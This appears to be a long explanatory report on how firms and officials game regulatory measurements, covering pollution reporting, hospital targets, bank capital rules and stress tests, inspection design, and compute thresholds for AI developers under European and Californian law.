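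Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential daily figures for 113 cities and concentrated on PM10, the airborne particles responsible for about three quarters of the days that missed the standard. City officials who wanted more blue-sky days could close factories or ban some cars from the roads, which would shift more days below the cut-off and could cause bunching. But the weather would still scatter the results, so there should be about as many days just below the cut-off as just above it. Ghanem and Zhang compared the height of the distribution immediately on either side. In 61 cities, it was significantly higher just below the cut-off. Chance alone would produce about six such results.

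The test showed no comparable breaks for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which seldom prevented a city from recording a blue-sky day. Ghanem and Zhang also compared pairs of similar cities and found that suspicious reports were more likely on days with good visibility and little wind, when a false reading would be harder to notice.

They call this suggestive evidence because they had no independent measurements to compare with the reports. The list of flagged cities changes somewhat with bin width. The method also can't detect a city that subtracts the same amount from every reading, because that shifts the whole distribution without creating a discontinuity. The number of flagged cities therefore doesn't indicate how much pollution went unreported.

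### Fewer deaths under a four-hour target

A waiting-time target for English emergency departments produces a clear spike in the number of patients leaving just before the four-hour limit. According to the NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a policy introduced in 2004 required hospitals to discharge, admit or transfer 98 per cent of patients within four hours of arrival, a share later lowered to 95 per cent. Managers who missed the target risked losing their jobs.

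*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) found evidence that the target changed patients' care, although English health care has a history of gamed targets and staff could have falsified times or moved patients to a ward to stop the clock. The paper used the bunching method to estimate how long patients would have waited without the target, then examined what happened to them. The target cut affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them. Mortality fell by 14 per cent. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), where Stoye and Hoe did some of this research, calculates that this meant around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13, at a cost of £20,000 to £30,000 for each year of healthy life gained.

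The extra admissions, rather than the shorter waits, might have saved these lives. Gruber and colleagues grouped patients by how ill they were and how crowded the hospital was. Deaths fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, not in those with the largest rise in admissions. In a column for VoxEU, they concede that this comparison isn't causal. The main estimates also depend on the curve. The target applied throughout England, so they had to extrapolate what would have happened without it from patients it affected less.

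Some of the spike may still be gaming. A patient who moves to a ward after three hours and 55 minutes counts as a success even if no doctor has yet reached a decision, and the study doesn't rule this out. But staff could not easily produce a fall in deaths by changing the time on a form. The spike at four hours is evidence that staff responded to the target, but judging whether they responded well requires data on patients' health, not just waiting times.

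### Credit losses at German banks

The second design needs a figure that the firm doesn't control, as the French payroll records came close to providing. For banks, loan defaults can serve this purpose. In 2007 Germany introduced the international rules known as Basel II, which let a bank choose to calculate its capital requirement from its own estimates of how risky its loans were. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed. (Regulators have since put a floor under requirements calculated in this way.)

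In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig compared banks' estimates of default rates with actual defaults, using the German central bank's data on individual loans. The estimates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. For example, if a model predicted that 100 out of 10,000 borrowers would default, between 150 and 200 did.

Banks introduced their models in stages, so Behn and colleagues could compare loans made under the new approach with loans made under the old one. The loans under the new approach had higher default and loss rates, yet the banks had to hold less capital against them. The global financial crisis began soon after the reform, and even a model fitted honestly to data from good years would have missed it, but the crisis hit both groups of loans, so it doesn't easily explain the difference. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans under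 the new approach, which suggests that they knew about the risk and left it out of the figures they gave the supervisor.

Banks chose whether to use the models, and smaller banks often didn't, so the two groups of loans may have differed in other ways. Cheaper capital could also have led banks to make riskier loans, which would be a real change in their lending in addition to any bias in how they measured risk. The higher interest rates are the best evidence of intent, but they are indirect.

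### Air quality when the monitors are off

In the United States, areas that exceed federal air quality standards face costly requirements. Some monitors run every day, but others run only once every three, six or twelve days, on a schedule anyone can predict, according to the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA OIG 2025).

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare the air around monitors with a six-day schedule on days when they were on and off. The air was cleaner on monitored days, by 1.6 per cent according to Law in Action's *When the Cat’s Away the Mice Pollute*. The difference was greatest in periods of high pollution, when an area was most likely to breach the standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions.

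A six-day schedule falls on every day of the week in turn, so quiet weekends can't explain the gap. But the satellites measure particles in the whole column of air, not just the air people breathe at ground level, and their data can't show who cut emissions.

The air was cleaner while the monitor was on, so nobody in this case needed to falsify a reading. But regulators use the monitored days to represent the whole year. If the other five days in every six are 1.6 per cent dirtier, the monitored average is about 1.3 per cent too low. That error is small, but it would make an area whose true average is 1 per cent over the limit appear to comply.

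### China automates its monitors

China later replaced the cities' own reporting with automatic monitors that were much harder to manipulate. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) used this change to check the earlier figures. They compared reported PM10 just before and just after the dates on which 123 cities automated a total of 654 stations. The dates came mostly from news reports, according to the American Economic Association. Reported PM10 rose immediately by about 35 per cent and stayed higher, while satellite measurements showed no change in actual pollution.

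This estimate measures how much cities under-reported, which the breaks that Ghanem and Zhang found do not, and it includes cities that had lowered every reading. Its main weakness is that the instruments changed at the same time as the people in charge of them. Satellite data rule out a sudden worsening of the air, but part of the jump could be a technical difference between the old and new equipment. Under-reporting was worse in poorer cities, which is harder to explain by equipment alone. It was also worse in more polluted cities, but an instrument that read every value too low by the same percentage would produce the same pattern.

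Greenstone and colleagues report that online searches for face masks tripled after automation, so the false figures had probably led residents to take too few precautions.

Automation didn't end the manipulation. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) describes the arrest of five environmental officials in Xi'an who had stuffed cotton yarn into the pipes of air quality detectors. A more recent paper, *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, describes a subtler method. Outside firms now operate the monitoring stations, and some cities have signed other contracts with the firm that runs their stations. Measured pollution drops around the time of signing. A reform led officials young enough for promotion to arrange more of these contracts, but had no effect on officials aged 58 and over.

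### Volkswagen on the road

Car regulators relied on a laboratory test in which the car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions on the road instead. Thompson, Carder, Besch and colleagues (2014) fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them over set routes chosen to represent conditions in Californian cities. They also drove one nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State.

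Two of the three cars were Volkswagens. One emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxide and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The EPA's checks on cars already in use had not detected the problem.

Three cars are a small sample, and a gap between laboratory and road emissions doesn't prove cheating, because hills and heavy traffic also raise emissions in cars whose makers haven't cheated. But the road tests gave regulators a reason to look, and in 2015 the regulators established that Volkswagen had installed an illegal "defeat device" in its diesels, software that recognised the laboratory test and turned the emissions controls down at other times. ICCT's *Real-world versus type-approval NOx and CO2 emissions from diesel cars in Europe* (2017) puts the number of affected cars in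 the United States at 590,000.

Later measurements give some idea of how much the software had concealed. Bishop, in *On-Road NOx Emissions Evaluation of the Repair Effectiveness for Recalled Volkswagen Group*, found that repairs cut the recalled vehicles' on-road nitrogen oxide emissions per unit of fuel by 83 per cent, and by 91 per cent in those with the full repair.

### Where gaming was more common

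Three conditions recur in these cases: the firm or official does the measuring, the inspection is predictable, and the penalty comes in one step.

| Case | Who produced the number | Outside check at the time | How the penalty or loss arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| French employers | The employer | Almost none | All at once, at 50 employees |
| Chinese cities before automation | The city | None that was reliable | One blue-sky day lost at the cut-off |
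| English emergency departments | The hospital | Not studied | One missed target per patient at four hours |
| German banks | The bank's own model | Defaults, but only later | Gradually, as estimated risk rose |
| American areas with six-day monitors | State and local agencies | None on the days between readings | All at once, above the standard |
| Volkswagen | The carmaker | A laboratory test with a known procedure | Pass or fail |

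The evidence is strongest for the first condition. When China automated its air monitors, control of the measurement changed and the reported figures jumped, although the cities and their air stayed the same. Data on French employers also support this condition, since the headcounts they declare bunch at 49 but those in payroll records don't. However, China's contracts with monitoring firms suggest that an independent measurer may not stay independent.

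Zou provides the best evidence on predictable inspection, because he compared the same places on days when officials knew the monitor would be on and days when they knew it would be off. Volkswagen's software also depended on predictability, since it could recognise the laboratory test only because the procedure was always the same.

The case for the third condition is weaker. German banks under-predicted defaults even though their capital requirement had no single threshold. Researchers can also find bunching only at thresholds, so their studies will include many thresholds whether or not thresholds cause more gaming overall.

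A 2020 rule change in France offers a partial test. Firms now take on the duties only after five consecutive years at or above the threshold, so briefly reaching 50 employees no longer triggers them. Mikayelyan and colleagues found that for every 100 firms declaring 48 or 49 employees on their tax returns, 41 declared 50 or 51 in 2018 and 52 did in 2022. But the gap had begun to narrow before the change, and from 2018 the authorities also sent employers an official headcount, which may have made declaring a false one seem riskier.

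## What happened when regulators changed how they measure

In 2020 France changed the test that triggers employers' duties, but not the duties themselves. Bank regulators have also tried this approach, or plan to. Most of their reforms are too recent to have produced results, so the case for them rests mainly on arithmetic, theory and comparisons between countries.

### Averaging over the year

Averaging means computing an indicator from many days in the period instead of one reporting date. Suppose a bank normally has €100 billion of repos outstanding and cuts them by 20 per cent for the last five trading days of the year. Its figure for 31 December falls to €80 billion, but the mean of 250 daily figures falls only to €99.6 billion.

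How much a five-day cut lowers the reported figure depends heavily on the number of dates in the average. The table shows how far the figure falls if the bank makes the same cut once a year, every quarter or every month.

| Figure the bank reports | Cut at year-end only | Cut at every quarter-end | Cut at every month-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Mean of 4 quarter-ends | 5% | 20% | 20% |
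| Mean of 12 month-ends | 1.7% | 6.7% | 20% |
| Mean of 250 days | 0.4% | 1.6% | 4.8% |

With quarter-end averaging, a bank can still get the full 20 per cent fall in its reported size by shrinking for 20 days a year. With month-end averaging, it has to shrink for 60 days, which costs more in lost business but still leaves it at full size for three quarters of the year. Only daily averaging makes the reported fall equal the actual fall in the bank's average size.

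The Basel Committee first used averaging against quarter-end dips in June 2019, when it revised the disclosure rules for the leverage ratio. Banks were to publish the ratio twice, once with repos and similar deals at their quarter-end level and once with the daily average for the quarter. A bank might have €40 billion of capital and €950 billion of exposures on the last day of the quarter, including €50 billion of repos. If its repos averaged €100 billion over the quarter, it would publish a ratio of 4.21 per cent using the quarter-end level and 4 per cent using the average.

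Publishing the gap may embarrass a bank, but it doesn't change what the bank must hold. Where the minimum requirement still uses the quarter-end figure, a bank gains as much as before by shrinking its balance sheet for that date. The best evidence that averaging the requirement itself works is the repo market comparison described earlier, in which EU banks that could use quarter-end positions withdrew more than banks that had to average daily. However, that evidence compares banks under different rules, not the same banks before and after a change.

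In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages for all ten of the G-SIB score indicators that had been measured on the last day of the financial year. It asked for views on daily, month-end and quarter-end averaging and preferred daily, which it said "would negate any window-dressing incentives". For example, the invented bank described earlier needed to cut its derivatives by about 10 per cent to drop a bucket. Under daily averaging, it would have to hold no derivatives for about 26 trading days, or a tenth fewer for the whole year.

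Banks would calculate the daily average themselves, so they would not have to send in their daily figures. They would submit it once a year, along with a month-end or quarter-end average as a check on data quality. Supervisors could also use the difference between the two averages to measure window-dressing directly at every bank, without the statistical assumptions that researchers have needed. For example, a bank that makes the 20 per cent cut at every quarter-end would report a quarter-end average of €80 billion and a daily average of €98.4 billion.

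Some indicators, such as assets without a market price, are hard to value every day. The Committee considered letting banks average these less often, but warned that banks could then shift their window-dressing to them. To spare smaller banks the work, it also considered requiring daily averages only from G-SIBs and banks close to the 130-point surcharge threshold. That would create a new threshold, and banks that wanted to keep less frequent measurement would have a reason to stay below it.

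The Committee expected to keep using the year-end value for one purpose, deciding which banks too small for the main sample must still publish their indicators. Banks must do so if their exposures exceeded €200 billion at the previous year-end, so a bank with €205 billion could still avoid publishing by shrinking for a few days in December. A higher threshold would affect different banks. Walker (2026) reports in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* that raising it to €350 billion would cut the number of these smaller banks that must publish by 60 per cent.

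Three industry associations rejected the premise of the consultation. ISDA's *Joint Response to BCBS G-SIB Window Dressing Consultation* (2024) argues that the focus on window-dressing "is not founded on robust evidence", though the associations said they wanted to help the Committee get better data over the year. Their objection is partly valid for the exact size of the effect, which depends on how the dip is measured, but it is a weaker argument against averaging, because a December dip distorts the score whatever its cause.

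A more practical objection is that the changes could reduce the supply of credit. *Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity, at a price* reports that they could calm the year-end repo market but also reduce the capacity of banks' balance sheets. Under the old rule, a bank could run an extra €10 billion of repos for all but the last ten trading days of the year without adding anything to its year-end indicators. Under daily averaging, the same repos add €9.6 billion, so the bank will probably charge more for them or do fewer. Clients would lose some cheap funding earlier in the year, though their funding in December would be steadier. That loss is an intended effect of the reform if the surcharge was meant to apply to a bank's usual size, and nothing in the logic of the score suggests that it was meant to apply only to the bank's size on the last day of the year.

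The Basel Committee had proposed to start on 1 January 2027, after a transitional year in which banks would report both year-end and average values. It was still reviewing this work in May 2026 (Basel Committee, 2026). It published final amendments on 16 October 2026, more than nine months after the transitional year was due to begin. Nobody has yet been able to compare banks' behaviour before and after the amendments.

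If averaging works as intended, December dips in derivatives should shrink most among banks just below a bucket boundary, since those banks had the sharpest dips under the old rule. If dips shrank equally at all banks, the evidence would be weaker, because a change in client demand could also be the cause. A rise in business that the indicators leave out would suggest that banks had switched methods. Averaging only prevents gaming through timing, so a bank that permanently relabels its loans or books them through a company outside the group still lowers its daily average by the full amount. The British bill leak of the 1970s lasted for months at a time, so daily figures would not have prevented it.

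### Smaller steps

A second reform reduces the reward for crossing a threshold without changing the reporting date. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal published in March, includes both this reform and averaging. American G-SIBs calculate two scores and face the larger of the resulting surcharges. Method 1 is close to the Basel score. Method 2 replaces the category for payments and similar services with a measure of short-term borrowing from financial markets, and multiplies most of the bank's own figures by fixed coefficients instead of comparing them with a world total. One bank's window-dressing therefore doesn't raise other banks' method 2 scores, although it does raise their scores under the Basel method.

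The method 2 surcharge now rises by half a percentage point for every 100 points of score. The Federal Reserve wants to reduce such "cliff effects" by using steps of a tenth of a percentage point. If the overall slope stays the same, the surcharge would rise one step every 20 points.

The threshold model from earlier gives some idea of the result. Take the bank that saves €175 million a year by dropping one bucket, and suppose that hiding 20 points of its score would cost the same amount, with the cost rising as the square of the points hidden. Suppose also that many such banks have true scores spread evenly between the lines. With a line every 100 points, the fifth of banks that are up to 20 points above a line game their scores. With a line every 20 points and each step worth €35 million, a bank will hide no more than 8.9 points, but 45 per cent of banks are within that distance above a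 line.

| Surcharge rises by | Share of banks that game | Most that any bank hides | Average hidden, all banks | Average shortfall in surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% every 100 points | 20% | 20 points | 2 points | 0.1% |
| 0.1% every 20 points | 45% | 8.9 points | 2 points | 0.045% |
| A smooth slope | 100% | 2 points | 2 points | 0.01% |

The average amount hidden is the same in every row. Smaller steps spread the gaming over more banks without reducing the total, but they reduce the harm because the surcharge is wrong by less. For a bank with €700 billion of risk-weighted assets, the average capital shortfall falls from €700 million to about €310 million, and to €70 million with a smooth slope. Banks also waste less money on gaming, about €5 million each on average instead of €12 million, because small amounts are disproportionately cheap to hide.

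A researcher who looked only for bunching might conclude that the reform had ended the gaming, because the large excess of banks just below each 100-point line would vanish. But the average bank would be hiding as much as before. A smooth slope produces no bunching, so bunching tests would miss the gaming, just as they miss a Chinese city that subtracts the same amount from every reading. These results assume that all banks are equally good at gaming. If they differ, the smooth slope also brings back the problem of reports that reflect skill at gaming as well as risk.

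The proposal would leave two large steps in place. The first is at a method 1 score of 130, where a bank becomes a G-SIB and its surcharge rises from zero to at least 1 per cent. In the same model, a bank would benefit from hiding up to 28 points to avoid a step of that size. The second affects banks whose surcharge comes from method 1. They would still face 100-point buckets, because the proposal's smaller steps apply only to method 2.

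The Federal Reserve's proposal would close a different gap in the measure of short-term funding by counting the amount of funding itself. The current formula divides this funding by the bank's risk-weighted assets and multiplies the result by 350. A bank with $200 billion of weighted short-term funding and $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets scores 70 points. If it adds $100 billion of risk-weighted assets without changing its funding, its score falls to 63.6, so it looks less dangerous after becoming larger and riskier. This is an expensive way to lower a score, because the bank would have to hold capital against the new assets. The formula already uses averages, but averaging does not fix the problem of dividing by risk-weighted assets.

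It would also adjust the method 2 coefficients every year for growth and inflation. With fixed coefficients, if a bank and the economy both grow by 5 per cent, the bank's score on those indicators rises from, say, 300 to 315, although its place in the economy hasn't changed. The bank moves towards the next threshold and eventually has a reason to reduce its figures. The adjustment removes that reason, but it also produces lower scores than the present formula would, which is a drawback for anyone who thinks the largest banks hold too little capital.

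The Federal Reserve took comments until 18 June 2026 on its new proposal, which rescinded a version from 2023. The rule was still not final by 1 December 2026. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified that finishing the rule would give banks more certainty in planning their capital.

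Bowman's agency is also considering whether to raise the fixed-dollar thresholds in its other rules every five years. At 4 per cent a year, a bank grows by 22 per cent in five years. If a bank just under a $100 billion threshold expects it to rise by about that much in two years, it may put off growing until then. Annual adjustments would make waiting less worthwhile.

### A floor under modelled risk

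Neither averaging nor smaller steps helps if the bank's own model produces the figure, as with the German banks whose models understated defaults. In December 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an "output floor" for this problem. A bank may still calculate its risk-weighted assets with its own models, but the total may not be lower than 72.5 per cent of what the standard formula gives. In symbols, the bank must use

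max(M, 0.725 × S)

where M is the total from its models and S the total from the standard formula.

Suppose S is €100 billion and an honest model would give €80 billion. If the bank must hold capital equal to 10 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, the honest figure requires €8 billion of capital. By choosing favourable assumptions, the bank could report M as €60 billion, but the floor would require it to use €72.5 billion, so it would save €0.75 billion of capital instead of €2 billion. Gaming can lower the figure the bank uses only as far as €72.5 billion, so a bank whose honest figure is already below that gains nothing.

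In the reporting model, a firm reports truthfully when reporting an extra point does not hurt it. A bank with an honest M of €60 billion is in that position, because a lower M would no longer reduce its requirement. Its models might therefore become more informative to supervisors once they stop determining its capital. The bank at €80 billion still has a reason to understate M. If many banks understate M until it just reaches the floor, supervisors should find an excess of banks with ratios of M to S close to 72.5 per cent. This is an inference from the reporting model. In practice, banks also use their risk models to set prices and limits, which gives them some reason to keep the models accurate.

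The floor applies to the bank's total, so a very low figure for one kind of loan can go unnoticed. Suppose the standard formula gives €30 billion for a bank's mortgages and €70 billion for its loans to companies, while the bank's models give €10 billion and €65 billion. The model total of €75 billion is above the floor, even though the mortgage figure is a third of the standard one. A separate floor for each kind of loan would catch this, but it would also penalise a bank whose mortgages were that safe.

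A floor also shifts attention to the standard formula, which has its own faults. The formula puts loans into broad classes, and two companies in the same class may have very different chances of default. A bank at the floor needs the same capital for a loan to either company but earns more interest on the riskier loan. It can therefore take on more risk without reporting any false numbers, much as Marlow Credit did when it turned away its sound borrowers. Supervisors originally wanted banks to use their own models partly to avoid this problem.

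The United States has since rejected the floor. According to *Europe’s next chore* (Wilkes, 2026), this leaves the EU with difficult decisions about its own version. Researchers may have to wait some time to see how banks respond to a floor in full force.

### Keeping the test secret

Firms can only target a threshold if they know where it is. In stress tests, regulators can choose whether to reveal this, because they run the models. In the American test, the Federal Reserve devises a hypothetical severe recession, uses its models to estimate each large bank's losses, and sets part of the bank's capital requirement based on that estimate. If banks knew the models, they could buy assets for which the models predict small losses, whether or not the assets are safe.

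In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), Leitner and Williams analyse whether a regulator should reveal its stress-test model to banks. Revealing the model leads banks to game the test, but if it is secret, a bank that fears failing may avoid investments that would be good for society and that the regulator would have accepted.

An invented example shows both effects. A bank could earn €20 million from a batch of hotel loans. If the regulator's model is harsh on hotel loans, the bank will fail the test and lose €50 million raising capital in a hurry. If the model is secret and the bank thinks it is equally likely to be harsh or mild, the bank's expected loss from the test is €25 million. That is more than the loans would earn, so the bank doesn't make them, even if the model is mild. If the regulator publishes a mild model, every bank makes the loans, including banks lending to hotels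 in towns where the model is wrong.

The regulator can keep the model secret and make the test easier. If the chance of failing falls from 50 to 30 per cent, the expected loss is €15 million and the bank makes the loans. Leitner and Williams show that an easier test can solve underinvestment, but that revealing some information may still be better, for instance when a capital shortfall does little harm. Their analysis doesn't support either complete secrecy or complete openness as a general rule.

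The US Federal Reserve (2026) finalised changes on 30 September that open its stress-test models to public comment. Its stated aims were transparency, public accountability and less volatile capital requirements. A secret model can contain errors that nobody outside will find, and a bank that can't predict its requirement has to keep spare capital that it might have lent. Secrecy is also hard to reconcile with the usual expectation that people can read the rules that bind them, since the model determines how much capital a private company must hold.

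The main risk is that banks will learn the models and choose their assets to suit them. If they all learn the same models, they may also choose the same assets, so that one mistake in a model affects the whole system at once. Public comment could make this worse. Banks have the most knowledge and the most money at stake, and they are more likely to point out an estimate that is too harsh than one that is too mild. Their corrections could each be right and still leave the model too lenient, because nobody asked for the corrections that would make it stricter.

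Gaming should show up in banks' holdings before it shows up in their losses. If banks move towards assets with low predicted losses after publication, especially if they pay more for them than other investors do, gaming is a likely reason. Good test results alone would be weak evidence against gaming, since Volkswagen's diesels passed a publicly known test by cheating.

A regulator could also keep only part of its test secret, publishing how its model works but withholding the details of the hypothetical recession until banks have filed their balance sheets. Banks could then check the method for errors without knowing whether that year's test would be hardest on hotels or on shipping. They would still learn which risks the model misses in any recession scenario.

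### Inspecting without warning

A regulator can also publish the rule in full and keep only the date of the inspection secret. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), Edward Lazear worked out when this is better than announcing the date, using the example of police on a road. If drivers know where the police are, they slow down only there. If they don't know, they slow down everywhere, or nowhere if the chance of a fine is too small to worry about.

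The same reasoning applies to days. Let g be what a firm gains from one day of gaming, P the penalty if an inspector catches it, and p the share of days on which an inspector comes. Announced inspections make the firm behave on the inspected days, provided that P is greater than g. Random inspections make it behave every day if

p × P > g

and otherwise on no day at all.

Suppose an inspector can check 10 of 250 trading days, so the chance of a random check on any given day is 4 per cent, and a day of gaming is worth £1 million to a firm. If the penalty is £30 million, the expected penalty under random checks is £1.2 million for each day of gaming, so the firm complies all year. Announced checks would secure compliance on only ten days. With a penalty of £15 million, the expected penalty falls to £0.6 million and random checks no longer deter the firm, but announced checks still secure the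 ten days. Random inspection is the better choice when inspectors are numerous or penalties are heavy. A regulator with few inspectors and small fines may do better to announce its checks and choose the days or places that matter most.

Firms differ in how much they gain. If half of them gain £0.5 million a day and the other half £2 million, a random check with the £15 million penalty deters only the first half, but it does so all year. That still produces far more good behaviour than ten announced days would, but the firms it fails to deter are those with the most to gain, which may be the most dangerous.

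Lazear's argument is about deterrence, but random dates also make measurements more accurate, and this advantage doesn't depend on penalties. American air monitors that run every sixth day slightly understate pollution because the air is cleaner on those days. If nobody outside the agency knew the days in advance, the readings would on average represent the year correctly, even if no factory changed its behaviour. Some of the real improvement on monitored days would probably disappear, which is the reverse of Lazear's point about the police.

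A bank's balance sheet on a random date has the same expected value as its daily average. If a bank cuts its repos by 20 per cent for five days in the year, there is a 2 per cent chance that the regulator picks one of those days, so the cut lowers the bank's expected figure by 0.4 per cent. Because banks keep daily records, the regulator can choose the dates after the year has ended, which gives the bank no warning.

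However, a sample is less precise than a full average, which matters near a threshold. Suppose Marlow Credit's loans average £10.1 billion over the year and vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. If the regulator averages 12 randomly chosen dates, and the variations on those dates are independent, Marlow's measured average will fall below the £10 billion threshold about one year in four by chance. Where computers already record the figure every day, a full average is better. Random checks suit things that are expensive to examine, such as a factory's chimney or the reasoning in a loan file.

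An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides some of the best direct evidence on reforming inspections. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors' reports became more truthful, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

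The factories were chosen at random, so the difference is unlikely to have come from anything except the reform. None of the bank studies can establish cause as firmly. But the regulator changed several things together, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the unannounced second measurements and how much came from auditors no longer depending on the factories for their pay.

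## Compute and capability thresholds for AI developers

The Gujarat experiment recorded how firms behaved under two different rules, but no such record exists for AI developers. Legislators in Europe and the United States have tied duties to the amount of computation used to train an AI model, and some developers want thresholds on capability itself. Because these rules are new and developers usually keep the relevant figures secret, almost nobody has measured how developers respond. The evidence consists mainly of laws, proposals and developers' statements about their own models.

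### The lines in European and Californian law

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and models trained with more of them have usually been more capable. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's capabilities.

*Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". Regulators presume that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The *EU AI Act* regulates these models more strictly, and their providers must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

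California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, defining a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer of such a model must publish a transparency report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

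The European threshold is less rigid than the Californian one. According to the law firm Freshfields, a provider can contest the classification by arguing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold into the stricter class, according to the July 2026 text reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations might therefore gain nothing in Europe, whereas stopping at 9.9 × 10²⁵ avoids California's frontier duties for that model.

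### How developers count operations

European providers must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or they come to expect that it will. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that the notice must include their compute estimate and the method behind it. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) cover two methods, one based on hardware and the other on the model's architecture.

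The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice and the training time. Suppose 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, run at 40 per cent of that speed, and train a model for 30 days. The total is about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the European threshold of 10²⁵. If the developer puts the share at 38 per cent, the total is 0.98 × 10²⁵, just under it. The architecture method starts from the size of the model and the amount of training text. For common designs, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations. When the total is close to the threshold, an engineer acting in good faith could sometimes justify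 an estimate on either side.

Developers can't avoid the thresholds just by renaming the last part of training. The recital that explains the European threshold counts pre-training, the generation of synthetic data and fine-tuning, and SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The rules are less clear when a second company does the later training. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes an indicative test, under which a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, another company could add almost 0.8 × 10²⁵ without meeting this test.

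Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", leaves a larger gap. The student may need few operations of its own because it builds on the teacher's training. The European recital counts the operations used to generate synthetic data but doesn't mention those used to train the teacher. New York legislators tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act that they passed in June 2025, which was later amended. That version covered students of frontier models only if the student's computing cost exceeded $5 million, so it left out cheaper ones.

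Neither threshold counts the computation a model uses after release. A developer can train a smaller model and run it longer on each question, or have it attempt a problem 100 times and keep the best answer. These methods have ordinary commercial uses, so a developer that adopts one isn't necessarily avoiding the law.

### Falling compute without evidence of avoidance

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops Claude, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. A commenter replied that "most" leaves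 open the possibility that the largest models used more.

Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third every year. A model that would take 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations to train this year would take 0.8 × 10²⁶ next year. Next year's model would be just as capable but would no longer trigger the Californian duties, even if its developer had never thought about the threshold. Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique don't describe this decline in required compute, because both concern reactions to a policy.

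Developers want to spend less on compute whether or not a threshold exists, so lower compute alone is weak evidence of gaming. A cluster of models just under 10²⁶ FLOPs would be more suspicious. Anthropic has stated that some of its models used considerably less than 10²⁶. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also proposed since June 2026 that regulators lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains models more efficiently.

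A company trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to ask for a lower threshold, as Anthropic did, but the request burdens Anthropic less than it seems to because the EU already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic's claim of superior efficiency is also good publicity. Outsiders can't check whether training runs bunch just below a threshold because they don't have training figures from enough developers.

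Lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about two years of progress at the invented rate, but it would also bring in weaker models from developers with less efficient methods. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the European threshold when advances such as better algorithms make this necessary, whereas changing the figure in SB 53 takes new legislation. The European recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also calls for capability benchmarks alongside the compute figure. McCandlish similarly thinks regulators should consider what models can do and how much they speed up AI research.

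### Perplexity as a yardstick

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, dismisses this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism would be fair if developers alone decided which safeguards were sufficient.

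Altman and Brockman's yardstick is perplexity. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers could use it to compare models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. An average loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

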